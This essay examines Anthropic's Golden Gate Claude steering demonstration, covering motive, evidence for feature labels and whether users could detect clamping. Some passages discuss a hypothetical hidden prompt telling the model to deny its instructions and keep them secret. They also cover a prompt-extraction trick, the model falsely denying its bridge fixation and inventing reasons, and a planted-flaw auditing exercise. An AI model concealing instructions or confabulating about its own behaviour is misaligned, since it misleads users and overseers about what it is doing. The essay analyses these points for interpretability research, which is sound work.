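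Two days after this argument began, Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, which was well suited to attracting attention. It was funny, avoided any obviously dangerous subject, and lasted only a day, and anyone could understand it without knowing what a sparse autoencoder is. It would have been more useful as an experiment with a slider for the feature's strength or a second feature to compare. Anthropic said its goal was "to let people see the impact our interpretability work can have." It posed no research question in the announcement and didn't promise to report any results from the conversations. It did say at the end that the same techniques could change features related to deception, criminal activity and dangerous code, and might help make models safer, but visitors couldn't test that with the bridge feature alone.

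Anthropic's *Newsroom* lists Golden Gate Claude under "Product" and the summary of the paper under "Interpretability". This is weak evidence of a commercial purpose, because the company may have used the "Product" category for anything it put on claude.ai. News coverage was largely favourable, which a company would want. For example, TestingCatalog's *Introducing Golden Gate Claude* called the model a clear demonstration of the research's objectives.

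Anthropic has continued to use the demonstration in its public case for interpretability. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay calling for more such research, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, presents the demonstration as the most memorable use of the method. But he also concedes that there is "still a gap from abstract theory to practical value," which is close to Casper's main complaint. As a step towards closing that gap, he describes an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. He also says that Anthropic will try to apply interpretability commercially to gain an advantage over its competitors.

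### Motive and evidential weight

These details make it likely that publicity was one purpose of the release, and Anthropic came close to saying so when it stated its goal. They are much weaker evidence for the charge of safety washing, because a company could have chosen a harmless, funny feature and put it online for a day whether it sincerely wanted to explain its safety research or mainly wanted to look responsible. There was also some public demand. Before the release, a popular X user called Roon had complained that every minute without access to the bridge model was wasted. Mowshowitz thought the paper's presentation was somewhat hyped but was confident that the researchers were mainly trying to make real progress on safety.

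Even if publicity was the only motive, people still have to decide how much the demonstration should change their view of the label. Anthropic probably would not have released the model if the steering had failed, so the public could only have seen a success. In the simplest case, that is not a reason to ignore the demonstration.

Suppose that clamping a correctly labelled feature makes the model dwell on the bridge with probability s, and that clamping a wrongly labelled one does so with probability q. Suppose also that Anthropic never releases a failure and releases a success with probability r, whichever kind of feature produced it. The public then sees a successful demonstration with probability rs if the label is right and rq if it is wrong. The r cancels, so the likelihood ratio is s ÷ q. With the invented figures used earlier for a bridge feature and a tax-law feature, 20% and 1 in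 10,000, the ratio is 2,000. Hiding failures would therefore not change what people could infer from a demonstration they had seen, though it would affect what they could infer from seeing none.

The argument is stronger if Anthropic could keep trying until something worked. Suppose it tried 20 steering strengths, each with an independent chance of success, and released the best result. A correctly labelled feature would then succeed at least once with a probability of about 99%, and the tax-law feature with a probability of about 0.2%. The ratio falls from 2,000 to about 500, which is still strong evidence. But a feature that really represents San Francisco's landmarks, with a 10% chance on each try, would succeed at least once with a probability of 88%. The ratio between the bridge label and the landmarks label falls from 2 to about 1.1, so the demonstration would be almost no help in deciding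 which is right. Real attempts at neighbouring strengths would tend to succeed or fail together, so the ratios would fall by less.

Choosing which feature to demonstrate is a different kind of selection. One of the paper's authors assured Mowshowitz that the team had not cherry-picked its examples, and Mowshowitz thought the published random features supported this. Cherry-picking would not make the bridge feature's effect on Claude any less real, but it would matter for anyone who took that feature's label as typical of the others.

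The calculation also assumes that Anthropic described the alteration truthfully. A company seeking publicity has some incentive to make its method sound more precise than it is. That motive is therefore more of a reason to doubt the description than to doubt what users could see in their conversations.

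## Whether users could tell a clamped feature from a hidden prompt or fine-tuning

Visitors to claude.ai in May 2024 could learn what Anthropic had done to Golden Gate Claude only from the company's announcement and the model's replies. Even technically skilled users relied on the announcement for the method. Willison told readers that Anthropic had boosted the weight of the bridge feature, restating the company's explanation. Users could check that explanation only by looking in the replies for signs that Anthropic had clamped a feature rather than used another method, such as a hidden prompt or fine-tuning.

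### Five ways to make a model talk about a bridge

Anthropic said it clamped the bridge feature, but it could have made Claude talk about the bridge in other ways. The easiest would have been a hidden system prompt telling Claude to bring up the bridge in every answer. Anthropic could also have fine-tuned Claude on conversations full of references to the bridge, built a steering vector by hand, or clamped a neighbouring feature, such as one for San Francisco's landmarks in general.

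The table lists what a user might see in each case. These are predictions based on how the methods work, and nobody measured them on Golden Gate Claude.

| Change to Claude | Understanding of questions | When told to stop | When asked why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden system prompt | Normal | Usually stops, unless the prompt forbids it | Mentions an instruction, or denies having one if told to |
| Fine-tuning | Normal after light training, worse after heavy training | Often fails | Probably invents a reason |
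| Hand-built steering vector | Worse at higher strengths | Often fails | Probably invents a reason |
| Clamped neighbouring feature | Worse at higher strengths | Often fails, perhaps turning to other landmarks | Probably invents a reason |
| Clamped bridge feature | Worse at higher strengths | Often fails | Probably invents a reason |

Users reported all three kinds of trouble: the misunderstood offer to pass on a message, the three lost rounds of riceissa's game, and the model's denial that it kept mentioning the bridge. The model also misunderstood the game at first and suggested playing with other landmarks.

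The misunderstandings are the best evidence against a simple hidden prompt, because an instruction to mention the bridge shouldn't stop Claude from understanding an offer, but strong steering can. In the appendix to *Evaluating Feature Steering*, Durmus and colleagues (2024) asked a model to complete "I asked the nurse a question, and" while steering a feature labelled "Gender bias awareness". Without steering, the model offered several endings, some with "he" and some with "she". At a steering factor of 5, it completed the sentence and added a comment about women in nursing. At 12, it ignored the sentence and talked about the shortage of men in elementary teaching.

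Fine-tuning can also damage a model's abilities. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned the open model Gemma 2 9B for an unrelated purpose, and its score on a test of school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. A model that misunderstands questions may therefore have been fine-tuned, though a company preparing a public demonstration would probably have noticed damage that severe.

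A change that spills over into other subjects doesn't show that a model was steered, because a prompt can cause one too. Durmus and colleagues gave a model prompts about abortion and then asked it multiple-choice questions about immigration. It chose anti-immigration answers 16.3% of the time when the prompt said it generally supported abortion rights, and 51.45% when the prompt said it generally opposed abortion.

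The games that Golden Gate Claude lost are harder to interpret. Clamping continues at every token whatever the user asks, so it should make the bridge hard to avoid. In the first round, Golden Gate Claude mentioned the bridge even while saying it would answer "without mentioning the massive bridge this time". But riceissa didn't play the same game with ordinary Claude, which might also have mentioned the forbidden subjects after a user had named them so often. A system prompt instructing the model never to drop the subject could have produced the same result.

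A defender of the hidden-prompt theory could suppose that Claude had a longer prompt, with instructions to mention the bridge constantly, misunderstand some questions, lose games and deny everything. This would explain the replies about as well as clamping does. The main argument against it is that Anthropic had no good reason to write such a prompt, which is a judgement about the company. A user could have asked the model to repeat any text that came before the first message, which sometimes exposes a system prompt. But if the model revealed nothing, the prompt might have included an instruction to keep it secret.

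The model's replies are even less useful for distinguishing among the last three rows of the table. In all three, Anthropic would have pushed the activations in a direction associated with the bridge, and a user could not see which direction or how the researchers had found it.

### Writing the same change into the weights

Anthropic also contrasted its method with fine-tuning, which it said uses extra training data to create "a new black box". The contrast fairly describes how Anthropic found its change but exaggerates how much the altered model differs from one with new weights.

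On a token where the bridge feature is normally inactive, f(x) is zero, and the clamping formula reduces to:

x′ = x + cd

Both c (the clamped value) and d (the feature's direction) are fixed, so clamping adds the same vector to every such token. Many neural network layers already end by adding a fixed vector, called a bias, which is part of the model's weights. Suppose that the last layer before the middle of the model adds Wh + b to the residual stream, where h is what the layer has computed so far, W is a table of weights and b is the bias. If an engineer replaces b with b + cd, the layer adds:

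Wh + (b + cd) = (Wh + b) + cd

This produces exactly the same result as clamping on those tokens, but the change is in the weights, so nobody has to edit the activations while the model runs. If the layer has no bias, the engineer can add one.

The two models differ only on tokens where the feature would have been active anyway. Clamping sets the feature's strength to c, while the new bias adds c to its existing strength. At the paper's setting of 10 times the maximum, the difference in strength is at most about a tenth of c. It also occurs mostly on tokens about the bridge, when both models are already on the subject, so a user would be very unlikely to notice it.

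Researchers can also find such a vector by training. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a single bias vector on 8,000 examples to teach the open model Gemma 3 27B to report changes to its activations. They describe such a vector as "equivalent to an always-present steering vector". Someone could train a vector on conversations about the bridge in the same way. This would be fine-tuning by Anthropic's definition, since it uses extra data to change the model, but the resulting vector could behave much like a clamped feature.

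Anthropic's method was distinctive in how the company found the direction, which is the same advantage Pressman claimed for it over hand-built steering vectors. Ordinary fine-tuning usually adjusts many weights at once, and afterwards nobody knows what each adjustment does.

### How doubt about the method weakens the evidence

Suppose, for illustration, that a conversation turns to the bridge with a probability of 0.95 if Anthropic clamped a correctly labelled bridge feature, and with the same probability if it used a hidden prompt. The likelihood ratio between the two explanations is then 1, so a conversation about the bridge gives a user no reason to prefer either.

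If a user accepts that Anthropic clamped the feature, the remaining question is whether the label is right. The probability that the conversation turns to the bridge might be 0.95 if the label is right and 0.001 if the feature has nothing to do with the bridge. The ratio is 950, so a conversation that turns to the bridge is strong evidence for the label.

Most users would be somewhere in between. Let p be the probability that Anthropic described its method truthfully, and suppose that the alternative is a hidden prompt, which produces talk of the bridge whatever the feature represents. If the label is right, the probability of bridge talk is 0.95 either way. If the label is wrong, it is:

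0.001p + 0.95(1 − p)

Dividing 0.95 by this gives the likelihood ratio in favour of the label.

| Probability that Anthropic's description is true | Likelihood ratio for the label |
|---|---|
| 100% | 950 |
| 99.9% | 487 |
| 99% | 91 |
| 90% | 9.9 |
| 50% | 2.0 |

A doubt of only 1% cuts the ratio by about nine-tenths. More conversations hardly help, because a hidden prompt would produce those too. With any number of conversations, the ratio can't rise above 1 ÷ (1 − p), which is 100 for a user who is 99% sure of the company. The calculation also slightly favors Anthropic, because it assumes that the company was no more likely to use a hidden prompt if clamping the feature had failed.

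The misunderstood questions can make a user more confident about the method. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that they turn up in 30% of conversations with a clamped model and 5% of those with a simple hidden prompt. One such conversation is then six times as likely with clamping as with the prompt. A user who began 90% sure of Anthropic's description would become about 98% sure, and the ratio for the label would rise from 9.9 to about 52. But a hand-built steering vector would cause misunderstandings about as often as a clamped feature, so they don't help a user tell those two apart.

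### Asking the model

Users could also ask Golden Gate Claude to explain its behavior. When riceissa did, the model answered that it had "decided to be whimsical" and had pretended to be in San Francisco. This contradicts Anthropic's earlier statement that the model wasn't play-acting. But in the same reply, the model denied repeatedly mentioning the bridge, so its explanation deserves little trust.

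Anthropic later tested whether its models can notice changes to their own activations. Jack Lindsey, who co-wrote the May 2024 paper, ran the experiments and described them in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) also presents the work. For each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded a model's activations when it was about to answer "Tell me about" followed by that word, then subtracted the average for other words to get a steering vector. Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its activations, added one of the vectors on some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything.

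Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were best at detecting injected concepts. With the most effective layer and strength, they noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the models that Anthropic offered to customers claimed to detect one. That group included Claude 3 Sonnet, the model used for Golden Gate Claude, which did less well than the two Opus models when there was an injection.

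When Lindsey left out the opening explanation and asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection. Visitors who asked Golden Gate Claude about its behaviour without first explaining steering were in a similar position.

Lindsey counted a model's report only if the model could not have inferred it from its own earlier output. A model steered toward a subject may detect its repeated focus on it from its own text after a few sentences. A user can detect this the same way, so a report of it from Golden Gate Claude halfway through a conversation would have added almost nothing to what the user could already tell.

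Injected concepts can also lead a model to make up explanations. In another experiment, Lindsey forced a model to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model called it an accident. But when Lindsey had also added the word's vector to the activations before the answer, the model more often accepted the word as its own and invented a reason for it. Golden Gate Claude may have made up its story about being whimsical in a similar way.

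### Why a denial means little

Macar and colleagues looked for the cause of these reports, and of the many missed injections, in Gemma 3 27B. They found a group of features that push the model towards answering "No" when asked whether it detects an injected thought, and an injection has to suppress these features before the model will say yes. When they removed the direction in the model's activations that is associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. A bias vector they trained raised detection by about 75 percentage points on concepts it had not been trained on, with no false alarms.

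In many of the missed injections, therefore, the model could have reported the change but answered "No" by default. If Claude 3 Sonnet had a similar default, Golden Gate Claude's denials are not evidence against Anthropic's description.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained seven open models to report steering. The best, Qwen 2.5 32B, was tested on 121 concepts that were absent from its training. It detected 95.5% of injections, correctly named 71.2% of the concepts, and raised no false alarms when nothing had been injected. Before this training, the seven models had detected between 0% and 8.1% of injections.

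This ability carried over to vectors that pointed in roughly the same direction as those used in training, but detection fell to between 1% and 9% for vectors that the researchers had built by other methods and that pointed elsewhere. A direction from a sparse autoencoder might belong to either group. The trained models were also easier to steer than the originals, so a Golden Gate Claude with this training might have reported the steering and still kept talking about the bridge.

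### Detecting a change and identifying its cause

To identify the source of its behavior, a model would have to distinguish a clamped feature from a prompt or fine-tuning, not just notice that something was unusual. The evidence that models can make this distinction is poor.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested this almost directly. They added a steering vector while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first part of a conversation, removed it, and then asked the model whether this had happened. Giving the model a document on how it might detect such changes raised the probability of a "yes" after an injection from 0.3% to 39.9%. They also tried falsely telling the model that researchers had fine-tuned its weights to favour a concept. With the same document, it distinguished altered from unaltered trials with 70% accuracy under the true description and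 84% under the false one, so it was at least as ready to report fine-tuning that had not happened as the injection that had.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested whether models could tell if researchers had injected a thought, manipulated the prompt or done nothing. Some trials used a steering vector to inject the thought, and others used a message such as "You are obsessed with X", much like the hidden prompt that a sceptic might suspect behind Golden Gate Claude.

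With one wording of the task, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 40.2% of the real injections as injections and 37.6% as prompts. When the researchers had used only a prompt, it labelled 17.3% of cases as injections and 27.7% as prompts. The label "injection" was about 2.3 times as likely after a real injection as after a prompt, so it is weak evidence of an injection. The label "prompt" was also more likely after an injection than after a prompt.

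Gemma 3 27B did worse on a version with only two possible answers, injection or nothing. It reported an injection in 48.5% of the trials with an obsessive prompt, but in only 10.9% of those with a real injection. If Golden Gate Claude had behaved like this, a claim that someone had injected the bridge into its activations should have made a user more suspicious of a hidden prompt. The rates varied widely between concepts, so their ratios are only a rough guide.

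Singh and colleagues concluded that models may only be detecting that something is odd. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, argued that this does not count against introspection if the report depends on the internal change. They kept the text the same, added a concept vector at one of ten marked tokens or at none, and asked the model which token they had changed. Three open models picked the right token in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten. Accuracy was low when they instead put the concept's name in the text at that position, without an injection, so the models were not just reacting to the word.

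This is good evidence that models can detect some internal changes. It is less relevant to Golden Gate Claude, because Zou and colleagues never asked the models to tell an injection from an instruction. Their task also relied on one token differing from the others, whereas the May 2024 paper describes clamping the feature at every token.

Even with better detection, users would still be relying on the system they were trying to check. They would read the model's report on the same website, and a hidden prompt could tell the model to claim that Anthropic had clamped a feature.

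### Reasons to believe Anthropic

Anthropic's description of Golden Gate Claude looks credible because the company seems to have had little reason to lie, and a lie would probably have been found out. People usually judge a company's description of its own product on these two points.

The description was public and specific, and many people knew enough to contradict it. Templeton and colleagues' paper has 26 named authors, and other employees must have helped put the model on the website. Any of them could have exposed a fake, either at the time or after leaving the company. Exposure would have cast doubt on the paper as well as the demonstration. The company presents itself as careful about safety, and it would have been risking that reputation for a lighthearted demonstration.

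Anthropic also had little to gain from misdescribing its method, since it already had one that worked. The main reason to use a hidden prompt instead would have been convenience, because adding a prompt takes less engineering than running a modified model for the public. But a company that wanted easy publicity would probably have written a prompt for a charming, bridge-loving assistant that still understood its users. Golden Gate Claude's misunderstandings made the product worse, and they are what one would expect if Anthropic had really clamped the feature. Later attempts to repeat the demonstration on open models also make Anthropic's description more plausible, since they show that the method can work.

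These reasons give more support to Anthropic's general claim, that it steered Claude with a feature, than to the details. The 26 authors knew how the paper's experiments worked, but some of them may not have known exactly what was running on claude.ai. Anthropic denied adding a new system prompt that told Claude to pretend to be a bridge, but the model may still have received the website's usual instructions. An honest team could also have adjusted the clamp's strength after trying the model, or clamped a second, related feature to make it more entertaining, and still have considered "precise, surgical change" a fair description. Employees would be much less likely to speak up about such changes than about a faked demonstration.

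## Whether steered behaviour confirms what a feature responds to

If Anthropic clamped feature 34M/31164353 exactly as it described and changed nothing else, the public's conversations are good evidence of the feature's influence, because raising its activation made Claude write about the Golden Gate Bridge. But Anthropic based the label on texts that Claude had read, and most people would take "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" to mean a feature that responds to the bridge. That would mean that when ordinary Claude reads ordinary text, the feature is active only when the bridge is present (specificity) and whenever the bridge is present (sensitivity). The steered model's replies are at best indirect evidence for this.

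### What clamping hides

The effect of strong clamping depends almost entirely on a feature's direction d, which the SAE's decoder supplies, and very little on the encoder, which determines when the feature is active. Suppose two SAEs have features with the same direction and maximum strength but different encoders, so that one feature is active on texts about the bridge and the other on texts about tax law. In a conversation about pretzels, neither feature would be active without clamping, so the two clamped models would behave identically. They would differ only slightly even on tokens about bridges or taxes, so a user could not tell which encoder Anthropic had.

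An SAE is unlikely to end up with the tax-law encoder, because training penalises every activation and so favours an encoder that turns the feature on only where adding d makes the rebuilt vector more accurate. The feature should therefore be active roughly where Claude's own vector already points along d. If Claude uses that direction both when it reads about the bridge and when it is about to write about it, steered behaviour is a fair guide to what the feature responds to. This assumption about Claude can fail even in a very simple network. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) found features in a toy model that were never active when their concept was present, although pushing them still steered its output towards that concept.

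### How Anthropic scored specificity

Anthropic did measure specificity, using ordinary text and no steering. Templeton and colleagues took roughly 1,000 activations of the bridge feature from the text used to train the SAE. They asked Claude 3 Opus to score how well the label fit each one:

- **3:** the label cleanly identifies the text on which the feature is active.
- **2:** the label is loosely related to that text, or related to words near it.
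- **1:** the label is only vaguely related to the passage, or related to a distant part of it.
- **0:** the label is irrelevant to the whole passage.

The researchers checked some of the scores by hand, then plotted them all against how strongly the feature was active. Claude 3 Opus rated all the texts highly consistent with the label where the feature was strongly active. The scores were lower where it was weaker.

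They offered several possible reasons for the decline. The feature's strength might represent Claude's confidence that the bridge is present. The feature might be strongest on the bridge and weaker on related things, such as other San Francisco landmarks. The SAE might have separated the concepts imperfectly, or other directions not quite at right angles to d might be interfering. The label might also be slightly wrong in a way that shows up more clearly when the feature is weak. The scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

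The researchers also chose the bridge feature and three others they scored the same way because their labels were easy to judge. They scored randomly chosen features separately.

### The median activation

One critic of the paper used the same scores to argue against the feature's label. Most of the feature's activations are weak, and on the critic's reading of the chart, the text at the median activation is "irrelevant" to the bridge. The critic accepted that the feature corresponds to the bridge at very high strengths, but compared naming it after those cases to calling water "the drowning liquid".

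Anthropic's feature pages make weak activations easy to overlook because they draw example texts from equal intervals of strength between zero and the maximum. Even if nine-tenths of the activations are in the lowest interval, they get only one interval's share of the page. The critic suggested printing the percentage of activations in each interval.

Templeton and colleagues already answered part of this objection in the paper. They didn't expect very weak activations to mean much, and they saw that rounding these down to zero could improve specificity without making the rebuilt vector much less accurate. They also argued that high specificity matters most for the largest activations, because those have the most impact on the model's behaviour.

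An invented example shows how both sides can be right. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 tokens. On 900 of them, its strength is 1 and the text is unrelated to the bridge. On the other 100, its strength is 50 and the text is about the bridge. The median activation, like 90% of all activations, comes from unrelated text. But the strengths add up to 5,900, and 5,000 of that, about 85%, comes from text about the bridge.

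The argument about impact holds for a single feature because the decoder multiplies d by the feature's strength, so an activation of 50 adds fifty times as much to the rebuilt vector as an activation of 1. But weakly active features can still matter. In two worked examples, Templeton and colleagues removed active features one at a time and measured how much Claude's prediction changed. The correlation between a feature's strength and the effect of removing it was only 0.12. This figure compares different features, so it doesn't contradict the argument about a single feature.

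The label therefore accurately describes what Claude is reading when the feature is strongly active, but a detector that flagged the bridge at any activation above zero would be unreliable.

Golden Gate Claude could not help settle the dispute. A feature set to 10 times its maximum is 100 times as strong as it is at a tenth of its maximum. Even if Anthropic used a lower setting on claude.ai, the feature was probably still far stronger than it ever is on ordinary text, so users learned nothing about the weak activations that worried the critic.

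### One small test of sensitivity

Anthropic's only check of sensitivity used Wikipedia's definitions of the bridge in several languages. The researchers first removed any English in brackets, so the feature could not have been responding to the English name. A fuller test would include texts that mention the bridge in passing, describe it without naming it, or discuss its cables and maintenance budget. Templeton and colleagues warned that many features may represent something more specific than their examples reveal, and so would stay inactive on some texts that fit the label. The bridge feature is also active on pictures of the bridge, although Anthropic trained the SAE only on text. This broadens the evidence a little, but the researchers picked the pictures by hand.

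Conversations with Golden Gate Claude could not add to this evidence. Steering kept the feature on regardless of what the user wrote, so the replies did not show whether it would have activated without steering.

### What chat could tell apart

Anthropic's catalogue contains several features that could be confused with the bridge feature. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active features in the 34M SAE are:

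- the bridge feature itself
- a feature for the word "bridge" in many languages
- a feature for words in phrases that include "Golden Gate"
- a feature for the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges
- a feature for the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square.

Two more candidates in the smaller 1M SAE are the feature for tourist attractions and the one for transit infrastructure, which is active on trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and even wormholes.

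A single reply that mentions a bridge does little to rule out the transit label, since clamping the transit feature also made Claude mention a bridge. Many replies are more useful, because a model with the transit feature clamped should sometimes bring up tunnels or ferries, and one with the tourist feature clamped should sometimes bring up the Eiffel Tower. In the surviving transcripts, Claude keeps returning to one bridge in one city, which counts against both labels.

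Repeated mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge are weaker evidence against a broader label, such as "tourist attractions", than the number of conversations might suggest. Clamping adds the same direction every time. If a direction for tourist attractions were slightly more strongly associated with the bridge than with other attractions, adding it strongly might produce the bridge in every conversation. A hundred conversations would then provide much less evidence than a hundred independent tests.

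Labels connected with San Francisco are harder to rule out, because replies about fog and the bay would fit them too. Templeton and colleagues found features for Alcatraz and the Presidio among those closest in direction to the bridge feature, and features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite National Park further away. To tell these labels apart, someone with access to more than one feature would have to clamp each neighbour in turn, ask the same questions, and see whether a reader could match the replies to the labels.

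Even if readers matched every reply correctly, they would learn only what each direction makes Claude write about. To conclude that each feature also responds to that subject, they would need evidence that features in Claude usually respond to the subjects they make it write about.

### Anthropic's October 2024 study

Some of that evidence comes from a study of 29 features in the same model, Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic published five months after the demonstration. The researchers wanted to know whether they could predict the effects of steering a feature from the texts that activate it. They chose features related to social bias and political ideology, and steered each one at nine strengths between −20 and 20, a range they called arbitrary.

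At each steering strength, the researchers gave the model multiple-choice questions and sampled ten answers to each. MMLU and PubMedQA measured general and medical knowledge, and BBQ measured nine kinds of social bias. The remaining questions covered the model's opinions on abortion and immigration.

Steering between −5 and 5 did little damage to the model's knowledge. Outside that range its accuracy fell sharply, and at some settings the model became unusable. The researchers were surprised to find the same "sweet spot" for all 29 features, and they therefore looked for changes in bias and opinion within that range.

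| Feature steered upwards | What the researchers measured | Change between −5 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias | Up 10% |
| Gender bias awareness | Age bias | Up 13% |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-abortion answers | Up 50% |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-immigration answers | Up 21.6% |
| Immigrants taking jobs from native workers | Anti-immigration answers | Changed by 3.9% |
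| Left-wing political ideologies | Anti-abortion answers | Down 47% |
| Left-wing political ideologies | Anti-immigration answers | From 25% to almost none |
| Political neutrality | Anti-abortion answers | From 32% to 50% |

Several of these results fit the features' labels. The anti-abortion feature produced more anti-abortion answers, the left-wing feature produced fewer, and the neutrality feature brought them to an even split. Another neutrality feature and a multiple-perspectives feature tended to reduce all nine kinds of social bias. Raising the multiple-perspectives feature from 0 to 5 reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%.

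Anyone who relied on the labels would have predicted other results wrongly. The feature for awareness of gender bias made the model's answers more biased about gender. It affected age bias even more, although it isn't necessarily active on text about age. The anti-abortion feature does not appear to be active on text about immigration, but it changed answers about immigration more than five times as much as the immigration feature did.

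The immigration results show that inferring what a feature responds to from steered behaviour can be wrong. Someone who saw only the answers about immigration would have wrongly guessed that the anti-abortion feature was the one that responds to immigration, and that the immigration feature had little to do with the subject.

Anthropic concluded that there was a "disconnect" between the contexts in which a feature is active and the behaviour it produces, and added that there is no inherent reason for the two to correspond. In the May paper, Templeton and colleagues had listed this kind of divergence as one way their method might mislead them, but said they had "not seen evidence" of it.

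The two statements are compatible because the researchers looked for different things. For the May paper, they checked individual examples for the effect that the label predicted, while for the October study they also measured effects that the labels did not predict. Both include the feature for gender bias awareness. In May, the researchers clamped it while Claude completed a sentence about a nurse, and Claude chose female pronouns and explained that women have historically dominated nursing. That looked like a success, but the example could not have revealed an effect on age bias.

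Golden Gate Claude was more like the May examples. People noticed the bridge because they were expecting it. As far as the published record shows, nobody gave the model a standard set of questions to find out what else had changed.

The October results may not apply directly to the bridge. The study covered 29 features out of millions, and its small samples made the measurements noisy, so a change of 3.9% may mean very little. Labels such as "gender bias awareness" also leave the expected effect of steering unclear because, as Anthropic pointed out, they identify a topic without showing whether the feature increases or decreases anything. A feature that is active on complaints about immigrants taking jobs may be just as active on rebuttals. The effect of steering the bridge feature is easier to predict from its label, because a physical object has no opposing side. Claude may well use the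 same direction for reading and writing about the bridge, even if it does not do so for opinions about immigration.

Claude's opinions on the two political subjects may also be linked, since Durmus and colleagues found similar spillover between them with written prompts. So the anti-abortion label may be correct, and steering may have shifted related opinions too. But this makes it harder to infer a label from behaviour, since steering one concept can bring out related ones, just as steering strongly towards San Francisco fog might make Claude mention the Golden Gate Bridge.

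### Whether the strength scales match

The October range applies to the bridge demonstration only if the steering strengths in the two studies are comparable. The May paper gives strengths as multiples of the feature's maximum. In the October study, Anthropic used a "steering factor" without stating its unit, and described steering as adding a constant in the feature's direction instead of clamping the feature.

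The difference in method hardly matters, because strong clamping also adds a similar amount on every token. Both publications used the nurse sentence with the same feature, which allows a rough check on whether their units match. In May, at 5 times the maximum, Claude used "she" and "her", described nursing as historically female-dominated, and acknowledged that there are many male nurses. In October, at a steering factor of 5, it did the same three things in different words. Anthropic also referred readers to the May paper for the details of its method. The scales are therefore probably the same, although one sentence is weak evidence, and Claude might have given a similar answer at 4 or 7.

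If they are the same, the paper's bridge example, at 10 times the maximum, was well outside the range in which Claude kept its abilities and closer to the factor of 12 at which it lost track of the nurse sentence. If Anthropic used a similar setting on the website, that would explain why Golden Gate Claude misunderstood people. It would also mean that the public saw the feature in a model that no longer worked normally, so the model's replies would be a poor guide to what the feature does in ordinary Claude.

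### Input and output features in open models

Researchers working with open models have since measured how often a feature's inputs and outputs match. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* calculates both of its scores from the 20 tokens that a feature's direction would most directly promote. The input score is the fraction of the feature's top-activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, the researchers gave the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", strengthened the feature, and looked at the highest-ranked token from the list. They calculated

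P = (1 − r/V) × p

where r is the token's rank among the model's predictions for the next token, V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and p is the token's probability. The output score is P with steering minus P without it.

They scored 100 random features in each layer of two Gemma 2 models and found that few had both a high input score and a high output score. One feature had an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. It was active on the word "primary", but moderate steering had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". Another feature had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Steering it produced a sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

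Someone who talked to a model steered with the second feature would label it "hair". That label would describe the feature's effect on the model's output well, but none of its top-activating tokens was on the list of words for hair. The feature may have been active on the words just before hair is mentioned, which would make "hair" nearly right as a description of its inputs too. The conversation alone would not show which tokens activate the feature.

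Even the few features with high scores for both could be misleading. One had the word "contact" at the top of its list, but when the researchers steered it, the model kept writing "lenses". Anthropic's catalogue has a feature for phrases that include "Golden Gate", and steering it might likewise produce talk of a bridge because "Bridge" often comes next. Golden Gate Claude's hints about fog and the colour orange suggest that its feature represented more than a stock phrase, but people also often write about these things near the words "Golden Gate".

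In the Gemma models, input scores were high in the first half of the layers and output scores were high in the last third. Features in the middle layers scored low on both. Anthropic's bridge feature came from the middle layer of Claude and had an obvious effect on its output, so this pattern may not hold for Claude. The scores could also miss features that work through many later layers, because they consider only 20 tokens and a single prediction.

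Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared two kinds of label directly. They wrote one kind from texts that activate a feature, as Anthropic did. They wrote the other from the tokens that the feature promotes. They then tested the labels in two ways:

- **Input test:** a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, based only on the label. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average.
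- **Output test:** the researchers steered the feature and two random ones, then gave another language model the label and all three sets of text. The label passed if the model picked the right set, which it would do a third of the time by guessing.

For features in several open models, labels written from activating texts generally did better on the input test, and labels written from promoted tokens did better on the output test, often by wide margins. Combining the two kinds of information usually gave the best results on both tests.

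In one of their examples, a feature was active mainly on sentences about business and competition, but it promoted words about war. Together, these suggest that it represents war as a metaphor, as in "trade war" or "bidding war", which either kind of label can miss on its own. A user who talked to a model with this feature clamped might have heard only about war, with no hint that the feature usually responds to business news.

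Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the input and output labels of 100 Gemma features by hand. The labels were similar in 41% of cases. In 23% the output label was a broader version of the input label, and in another 23% the two described different aspects of the feature that made sense together. They found no clear relation in the other 13%. If Claude's features were similar, inferring what a feature responds to from what it promotes would be about right two times in five, partly right nearly half the time, and completely wrong about one time in eight.

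These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because they include only labels that had passed both tests. For the bridge feature, people also have Anthropic's activating texts, which agree with the behaviour, so it seems to belong with the 41%. The public conversations alone could not have shown this.

The output test would also be easy for the bridge label to pass. Random features are unlikely to make a model talk about bridges, so almost any label connected with San Francisco would be enough to identify the right text. A harder version would replace the random features with the bridge feature's close neighbours.

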